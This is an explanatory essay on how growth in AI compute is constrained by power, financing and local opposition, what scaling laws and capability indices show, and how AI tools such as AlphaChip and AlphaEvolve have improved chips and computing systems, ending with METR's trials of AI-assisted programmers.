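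Paying for electricity is a smaller problem than getting it. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion:

- $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment
- $2.2 billion for the buildings
- $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure

If the power infrastructure cost three times as much, the campus would cost only 10% more. Developers can therefore pay well above the usual price for a quick connection, but they still need a substation, a high-voltage line and a grid with spare capacity.

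Better chips slow the growth in AI's power needs but don't stop it. Dividing the growth in the largest data centre's compute by the growth in its power suggests that compute per watt increases about 1.4-fold a year. If the whole industry improved at this rate, AI would still need about 1.8 times as much additional power each year as the year before, because the amount of compute sold is growing 2.5-fold a year.

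Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. At the current growth rate, chip sales would increase almost sevenfold in that time, so developers have to start building long before they know whether the demand will exist. They can build many sites at once, as Anthropic's partners are doing, but this does not make any single site ready sooner. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, summarises research by three industry analysts who found shortages of workers and power even as construction kept accelerating.

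### Who pays for the chips

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI expected total spending on AI infrastructure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

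Even the current trend could not last long without faster economic growth. If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027 and kept growing by a factor of 1.7 each year, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2031. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that US investment in computing infrastructure will average 3.6% of national output from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway, electrification or telecommunications booms took. It was 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026.

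Companies are covering the gap with borrowed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's infrastructure, most of it for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. Broadcom backs $30 billion of that debt and will cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest backed portion and 8.5% on a smaller, unbacked portion that is repaid last.

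Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion when it announced its plans and above $47 billion by May 2026. The case shows that lenders will trust a fast-growing company when an established supplier shares the risk. It is weaker evidence about a downturn, because the supplier would lose sales and have to pay its customer's debts at the same time. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements can make risks more correlated and harder to see.

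Cloud companies use similar arrangements for their own data centres. As Van Nieuwerburgh explains, a separately financed company can borrow heavily against a data centre while the cloud company that rents it reports little debt. Repayment depends on demand for AI, how quickly the equipment becomes obsolete, whether power and hardware arrive on time, and the creditworthiness of a few tenants.

If lenders lost confidence, the effect on construction would fall mostly on data centres due to open in 2028 or later, because those already being built have much of their funding. Spending by the laboratories was still rising quickly in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

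### Local opposition

According to customs records and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the United States has received 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and China has received about 10%. Decisions by American towns and counties can therefore affect the world's supply.

Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) describes local opposition, AI's demand for power and Democratic control after the midterm elections as new political risks for American data centres. It forecasts that these risks will change which projects win approval and where investors put their money. The research Vincent summarises also lists local communities as a constraint on construction.

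If one town turns developers away, they can try another town or country, so local refusals may not reduce total construction much. But refusals make suitable sites scarcer, and a developer who has to start again may lose a power connection that took years to arrange. Restrictions by states or Congress would matter far more.

### Which limits AI could relieve

AI can most easily relieve limits that better software or design can ease, such as memory speed. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, so the chips read the large model's weights less often. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a rack's output by 1.6 to 2 times. AI could look for more methods like this and use them on chips that companies already own. It could also help design chips that do more work per watt or need less memory traffic, although those gains would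 spread only as fast as companies buy the new chips.

AI might also ease the shortage of money by earning revenue, which AI companies already spend on chips. AI would not have to do any research for this, but customers would have to find its work worth the price. Lenders can also stop lending before the revenue arrives.

Construction is harder to speed up. AI could plan a site, prepare permit applications and find places where the grid has spare capacity. Workers would still have to pour the concrete, install the transformers and string the power lines, at least until robots can. If planning took six months of a two-year project, reducing planning time to zero would shorten the project by only a quarter.

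AI can give communities more accurate forecasts of how a data centre will affect noise, water use and electricity bills, and a better design may reduce all three effects. But residents still have to decide whether they want one nearby. More capable AI could strengthen opposition if voters came to see each new data centre as a threat to their jobs.

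## What more computing power has bought in capability

More chips strengthen the improvement loops only if extra compute makes AI better at research or industrial work. Researchers have measured the effect of compute mainly by how well a model predicts text and how well it does on tests. In 2026 these two measures gave conflicting results on whether progress was accelerating.

### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how these predictions are scored, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model gives "chocolate" some probability of coming next. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token, and average the results. This average is the loss, which OpenAI reports as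 log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

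Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a model and its training text should grow at the same rate. Kaplan's group had advised companies to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. The DeepMind group's model, Chinchilla, outperformed one four times its size that had used the same compute but less than a quarter of the text.

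Hoffmann's formula also has a loss floor of 1.69, because even a perfect model could not predict exactly what someone will write next. The loss above this floor shrinks by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. The model in the table starts 0.25 above the floor.

| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
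| 10 | 0.18 | 1.87 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.78 | 16.9% |

Each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will rise from the amount in the top row to the amount in the bottom row in a little over four years.

Scaling laws do not predict how much ability a small fall in loss brings. According to Genewein and colleagues, progress will be slow if steady gains in ability need exponentially growing compute, but ability will grow exponentially if it rises in proportion to effective compute. They also consider anything in between possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

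### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Test scores measure ability more directly, but an individual test stops distinguishing between models once they can answer almost every question. The ECI avoids this problem by combining many tests. A statistical model is fitted to the results to estimate each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty. Epoch AI can then compare two systems that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

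Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the record for ordinary models rose by about 6 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The record for these models has risen by 14 points a year, reaching 162 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By mid-August, no model in the data had beaten that score, which was then two points below the trend line but within its 90% range.

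Meta's Llama 2 models give a rough idea of how much compute 14 points represent, because Meta trained every size on the same amount of text. The largest model took ten times as much compute as the smallest and scored 15 points higher. This matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues used, 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. At that rate, 14 points a year corresponds to 8.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, close to the estimates of 7.5-fold to tenfold from hardware and algorithms.

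A given increase in compute does not reliably produce the same gain in score, though. Llama 3.1's largest model took about 50 times as much compute as its smallest and scored only 14 points higher. The scores of small, old models are also very noisy. Llama 2's 34-billion-parameter version, for example, scored slightly below the 13-billion one.

Even so, exponential growth in effective compute should produce a roughly straight line on the ECI, and the data since 2024 fit one. The line is steeper than the earlier one, but it has not bent upwards, as it eventually would if each round of improvement made the next one faster. Because the ECI's scale is arbitrary, the abilities that matter most for AI research could still be accelerating even though the line is straight.

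Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, including one that reaches infinity, by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data can't rule them out. These three measures are weighted towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

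The steeper line may reflect a single invention that companies adopted at different times. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI data by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, though some people credit them for Anthropic's. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If so, each company's rate of progress doubled once, rather than continuing to accelerate. However, the data for individual companies are sparse, and the timing at Anthropic fits either explanation.

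### Separating chips from algorithms

A higher score could come from more compute or from better use of it, and prices offer one way to tell the two apart. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between companies. To reduce the effect of competition, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, since sellers of these have little room to charge more than their costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to algorithms.

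Despite this gain, the cost of running the tests on new models stayed level or rose, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

For training, the split between compute and algorithms is less clear, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a lower, and therefore better, loss of 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. By contrast, Adam, a popular method for adjusting a model's weights during training, had about the same advantage over an older method at every scale. The benefit of later refinements to the transformer was also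 about the same at every scale.

Researchers with the transformer but only enough compute to train the smaller models would have seen an eightfold gain. The rest of the 77-fold gain appeared only because companies had more compute. Measures of software progress usually count the whole 77-fold gain as algorithmic, so they overstate how fast software could advance with a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare each new model with a recent one. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the apparent gain from better algorithms is 3.3-fold. To measure the gain without extra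 compute, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

This error is much smaller than the one in the transformer example, as Davidson says, but it matters because estimates of the return to software research are so close to the threshold of 1. In his example, the growth rate of software efficiency falls by about 24%, which would reduce a return of 1.2 to 0.9, too low for software progress to accelerate on a fixed supply of chips. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to make the correction, since only they can run the comparison on their largest models.

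Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a much closer link between compute and software, in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Compute and METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Under this assumption, the growth rate of the horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of compute.

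If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, that would be a 43% slowdown on a logarithmic scale. A time horizon that had been doubling every 131 days would then take 230 days to double. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, Whitfill and colleagues find that AI would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

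Their assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so the result is not evidence against one. It does show how much a forecast depends on whether software progress needs growing compute. They offer some experimental support for their model but call it limited.

### The dispute over OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published data that seemed to show a sharp acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

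overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model that began to produce major mathematical results reached about 0.76. These values mean that the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is a probability of about 50%.

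*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one. METR puts the ratio between the two rates anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

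The scaling laws predict that loss will fall more slowly over time if compute grows at a steady rate, so something must have changed. AI may have begun to speed up pretraining research. A more ordinary explanation, which the LessWrong user gw argues for in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI solved its training problems, applied the accumulated research and then used compute that had been available for some time.

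The data fit this account well. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier, so the sevenfold ratio reflects the slow period as much as the fast one. If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute had grown only 1.4-fold a year during the slow period, it would have to grow about tenfold a year (1.4⁷) for loss to fall seven times as fast. That is close to the industry's normal rate, so a return to normal scaling could explain the whole speedup. AI assistance may still have helped OpenAI catch up, but its contribution cannot be separated from the researchers' own using the loss data.

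The flat period may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the data do not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so loss per token could stay level even as the models improve. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

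Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. This gives some support to gw's explanation, but the companies used different test data, so the two curves aren't directly comparable.

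Loss also does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The scores in Epoch AI's data are slightly closer, at 129 and 147. In both sets of scores, o3's lead equals more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

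In 2026, by contrast, loss fell sharply while the ECI stayed on its existing trend. Techkoll describes a hypothesis from three METR researchers that may explain this. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise test scores even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this skill before 2026 and from pretraining afterwards. If the hypothesis is correct, a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that ability is growing seven times as fast.

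### Copies, speed, deliberation and size

Genewein and colleagues expect extra compute to help further even if an AI system already matches a human expert. A company could use it to run more copies of the system, run them faster, let them reason for longer or train a larger model.

The number of AI copies would grow fastest. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, a company that could run one copy today could run ten billion, more than the number of people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year even if spending on chips stopped growing. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost less than $1,000 after ten years. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization" and point out that it doesn't require the best models to become more capable.

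More copies of a model mainly provide more labour. They can also solve harder problems, if someone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. A hundred attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand make success almost certain. But if the model has no chance of finding the proof, more copies won't help.

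A copy that runs ten times as fast could finish ten years of theoretical work in one, which additional copies could not do if each step depended on the last. Buying more chips does less to increase speed than to increase the number of copies. In the earlier example of Kimi K2.6, the rack needed 0.87 milliseconds to read the model's weights for each token, which limits a single copy to about 1,150 tokens a second. Another rack would double the number of copies without making any of them faster, unless the company could divide the model efficiently between the two.

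Letting a model reason for longer can improve its answers. Gundlach and Lynch's group cite evidence that test scores rise with the logarithm of the compute a model uses to answer, until they approach the maximum. As with training, each further gain of the same size needs several times as much compute. A model that reasons for longer can find mistakes and try other approaches, but it may never find an idea that is beyond its abilities.

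A larger model could have such ideas, but it takes more compute to run. Under Hoffmann's rule, a company with 100 times as much training compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Each token would take about ten times as much compute to produce. If the company's inference compute also grew a hundredfold, it could run 100 times as many copies as before if it kept the old model, or about ten times as many if it switched to the new one.

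Whether this counts as superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with a huge team of experts. If 50,000 human-level copies ran ten times as fast as people, they could do ten years of such a team's work in one year, as long as they coordinated as well as the experts and did not have to wait for physical experiments. By this standard, the group would be superintelligent even though each copy had only human-level ability. Chalmers's definition, based on the gap in intelligence between a person and a mouse, requires better individual minds, which copying and speed do not provide.

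Larger and better-trained models are the more plausible route to such minds, but neither scaling laws nor the ECI can show how capable those models could become. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, most of which people wrote, and the ECI measures performance on existing tests. OpenAI's mathematical results are more informative, because they came from a model with a much lower loss than GPT-4 and went beyond what mathematicians had achieved. But computers can check many of the answers in mathematics, so these results are weaker evidence of what AI can do in work that needs physical experiments or years of feedback.

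## Cases of AI improving chips and computing systems

Software can score a circuit or a layout before anyone builds it, so AI can learn parts of chip design by trial and error, much as it learns mathematics. Companies have used AI in chip design since about 2020, and their reports are the most direct evidence about the chip technology loop, in which AI improves the chips that later AI runs on.

### How an AI chip is made

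Architects first decide which units a chip needs, such as arithmetic circuits and memory, and how data will move between them. Engineers describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, and software turns the description into a list of components and connections. In the layout stage, designers choose a position for every component and a route for every wire. Verification engineers check throughout that the circuit does what the architects intended. The company then sends the design to a factory, a step known as tape-out, and the factory prints, tests and packages the chips.

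Novikov, Vũ and colleagues write in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that designing a chip often takes years, including months that skilled engineers spend rewriting circuit descriptions to save space and power. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) estimates that a human team needs months or years to explore possible architectures. Layout takes weeks or months, partly because designers wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate each attempt.

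| Stage | Usual time | Where AI has helped |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Months or years | Rules for managing a chip's fast memory |
| Circuit description | Months | Removing unnecessary parts of a circuit |
| Layout | Weeks or months | Positioning large components |
| Verification | Overlaps with the other design stages | Experimental agents that write checks |
| Manufacture | Several months for a first batch | Faster simulation of the printing process |

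### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip positions a chip's macros, which are large components such as memory blocks. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), published in *Nature*, described the method. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid and places one macro at a time, using a neural network that represents the components and their connections. Conventional software then positions the small components. AlphaChip learns through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completed layout based on the estimated length of the wires, how crowded they are and how tightly the components are packed.

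AlphaChip trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks, the separate modules of a chip, then laid out five blocks of a Google TPU chip in under six hours each. Mirhoseini and colleagues called the results superior or comparable to human layouts on all key measures. In their data, the slowest signal came closer to meeting its deadline in all five blocks. Other gains were less consistent. Power use fell in three blocks and rose in two. On average, it was about 3% lower, and the wires were about 2% shorter.

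Google has used AlphaChip in several chips since. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 blocks laid out by AlphaChip in the TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 in the v5p (September 2021) and 25 in Trillium (October 2022). In the v5e, the wires in those blocks were 3.2% shorter than in layouts by human experts, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. A chip has dozens of blocks, so the effect on the whole chip was smaller. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports wider margins over human experts in later generations, and says the chip designer MediaTek has adapted the method for its own products.

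The TPU team's use of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25 over several rounds of chip design, and a test of compounding needs data from several rounds. But the rise partly reflects the team's growing trust in AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues recall that persuading the team to use its layouts took a long time, even after they scored better than human ones. The rounds were also slow, with about 13 months between tape-outs.

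### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing software. A second team at Google compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The team found that simulated annealing did better. Google declined to publish the team's paper in 2022, after an internal committee concluded that the experiments did not support the paper's claims.

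Researchers at the University of California San Diego then rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released. In 2023 they reported that simulated annealing and commercial software outperformed Google's method. That September, *Nature* warned readers that it was investigating the original paper's performance claims. It also withdrew a commentary by Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego group, that had praised the work (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023).

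Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) collects the criticisms. Google had tested only five blocks and kept their designs secret. Google's six-hour figure left out the 48 hours of practice, and Google did not report how much effort the human designers had put in. Markov also repeated allegations of misconduct from a former employee's lawsuit.

Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and reply that the San Diego group tested a weakened version of AlphaChip. This version had not practised on other blocks, and it was trained with a twentieth as many processes collecting experience and half as many GPUs. The group also stopped some training runs early and used older types of chip. They say that AlphaChip without practice took 48 hours to approach what it could otherwise produce in six. They add that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells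 competing software, and had co-written one of the studies he reviewed without disclosing it. By their account, *Nature*'s investigation ended in their favour in April 2024. The journal removed its warning that September and published their addendum.

The San Diego group has since answered most of the technical objections. Its tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, later revised) used a model that Google itself had trained on 20 TPU blocks. The group also ran about ten times as many data-collection processes as before, trained for longer and added designs for a modern 7-nanometre manufacturing process.

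In nine test cases, simulated annealing scored better than Google's AlphaChip six times on the measure AlphaChip optimises, and it produced shorter wires seven times. AlphaChip had better overall timing in more than half the cases. Human experts did better than AlphaChip on five of six large designs. On one processor design, AlphaChip used 24 times as much computation as simulated annealing, while a commercial program used far less than either and produced wires 30% shorter than AlphaChip's.

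These tests do not cover the TPU blocks for which Google built AlphaChip, because those designs remain secret. In Google's own blind comparison on TPU blocks in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. Software licences prevent Google from publishing the details, so outsiders cannot check the result.

Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for leading chips. Public tests suggest that it usually does not beat other software, and they are better evidence on that question than Google's use. Researchers were still looking for ways to reach expert quality with reinforcement learning in 2026, when *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* proposed learning from human layouts.

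### AlphaEvolve

AlphaChip can only place components. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses general language models to improve any program that a computer can score automatically. It works in a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
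3. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, starting with cheap tests so that it can discard bad ideas early.
5. The most promising versions go into the database, and the loop starts again.

Automatic scoring filters out the language models' mistakes. It also restricts AlphaEvolve to problems that need no manual experiments, which excludes much of chip manufacturing.

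One of the first uses of AlphaEvolve was to improve how Google's data centres assign jobs to computers. A computer that has run out of memory cannot accept another job, even if its processor is mostly idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that leaves less capacity unused in this way. Novikov and colleagues tested it in a simulator and on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then introduced it across the company. Measurements afterwards showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. This is the strongest of the AlphaEvolve results because it was measured on a whole working system.

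AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a low-level program that runs directly on an AI chip. The kernel multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide the tables into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve sped up another kernel by up to 32.5%.

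The engineers' time saved may matter more to the improvement loops. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising the kernel took days instead of several months, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the previous time as weeks rather than months.

AlphaEvolve's weakest result was in chip design. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and included the change in a future chip. But the standard software that processes circuit descriptions independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

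### Cases reported in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding what a chip's fast memory should discard, a task that had taken people months. It also reduced by 20% the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does when it stores data. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, mentions a new TPU circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon, but the company gives no figures for the space or power the circuit saves.

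Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve. One customer, the semiconductor company Substrate, used it to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. The speedup lets Substrate's engineers study larger parts of a chip, but it has not yet led to a better or cheaper chip.

Kernels are a popular target because a computer can time each one and check its output. Meta's KernelEvolve, an AI agent cited in *Autopoiesis* (2026), writes kernels for several kinds of AI chip. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites two more systems from early 2026, K-Search and KernelFoundry, which write GPU kernels. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to programs that compute on encrypted data.

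OpenAI has used its models to help design the chip it is developing with Broadcom. Greg Brockman said on the company's podcast in October 2025, without giving figures, that the models had found large reductions in chip area. He added that OpenAI's engineers would have found the same reductions with more time.

Designing a whole chip without people is still a goal. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) surveys AI agents for chip design, including VerilogCoder, which writes circuit descriptions, and Saarthi, which verifies them. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design more fully. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* argues that AI could evaluate thousands of architectures in weeks, letting companies design chips for current AI models instead of guessing what models will need years later. This proposal would shorten the generation time of the chip technology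 loop, but the effect has not been measured.

### How large a gain would change the trend

AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, or 1% every nine days. If AI gave every new chip a one-time 1% improvement in performance per dollar, the industry would reach each later level nine days sooner, and growth would then return to 49% a year.

The table shows what happens if AI adds further gains on top of this trend.

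| Gain added by AI | Growth per year | Doubling time, in months | Improvement after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 21 | 54 times |
| 1%, once | 49% after the first year | 21 | 54 times |
| 1% every year | 50% | 20 | 60 times |
| 10% every year | 64% | 17 | 140 times |
| 1% every month | 68% | 16 | 178 times |
| 49% every year | 122% | 10 | 2,900 times |

To halve the doubling time, AI would have to contribute as much as everything else combined. That would take one 49% gain a year or a 1% gain every nine days. These gains would have to apply to the whole chip, so a 10% improvement in a circuit that accounts for a tenth of a chip's cost and performance would count as only one 1% gain.

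Growth is still exponential in every row. It would become super-exponential only if the gains kept getting larger or more frequent. If AI found 12 gains of 1% in the first year, 24 in the second and 48 in the third, annual growth would rise from 68% to 89% and then to 140%.

A small contribution from AI would be hard to detect, because the measured 49% already includes any help AI gave the chips' designers, and yearly growth has varied between 23% and 91%. Small gains are still worth pursuing for the money. For Anthropic, 1% of spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $100 million.

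### What case reports leave out

Companies choose which cases to publish, and they have little reason to publish failures. Novikov and colleagues reported both successes and failures in mathematics, where AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on about 20% of more than 50 problems and matched it on about 75%. For Google's own computing systems, they describe four successes without saying how many other tasks they tried, so AlphaEvolve's success rate on this work is unknown. Four successes in 400 attempts would be much weaker evidence of reliability than four in four, and any estimate of the net benefit should include the resources spent on failed attempts.

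A single saving also does not show that savings compound. The same unnecessary bits can be removed from a circuit only once, and a better formula for assigning jobs can recover only the capacity that was stranded. These savings last, but Google Cloud still advertises AlphaEvolve with the same figures of 0.7%, 23% and 1%, which do not show the savings growing.

Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better with stronger language models, which suggests that better AI finds better savings. But the savings so far have contributed little to AI progress. Shortening training by 1% lets a company use about 1% more effective compute in the same time. Judging by the past effect of compute on ECI scores, that is worth less than two days of progress at the recent rate.

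## Controlled tests of AI agents doing AI research

In controlled tests, researchers set a fixed task and a known budget, count every attempt, and compare the results with those of people or other AI models. These tests can provide details that company reports on systems such as AlphaEvolve leave out.

### Programmers with and without AI

In the best-known early trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks on software projects they already worked on, as Fortune reported. METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI for each task.

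That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about later ones. Still, the gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured is a reason to distrust surveys. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants' median estimate of their speedup from AI was threefold. Of the groups surveyed, METR staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

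METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but neither estimate rules out a slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and think the true speedup is probably larger.

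The trial had become harder to run because developers did not want to give up AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours without AI, and AI cuts three of them to two hours but doesn't help with the rest. AI then saves 27% of the total time. If the developer submits only the other seven tasks, the trial shows no saving.

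METR later tried a design that avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

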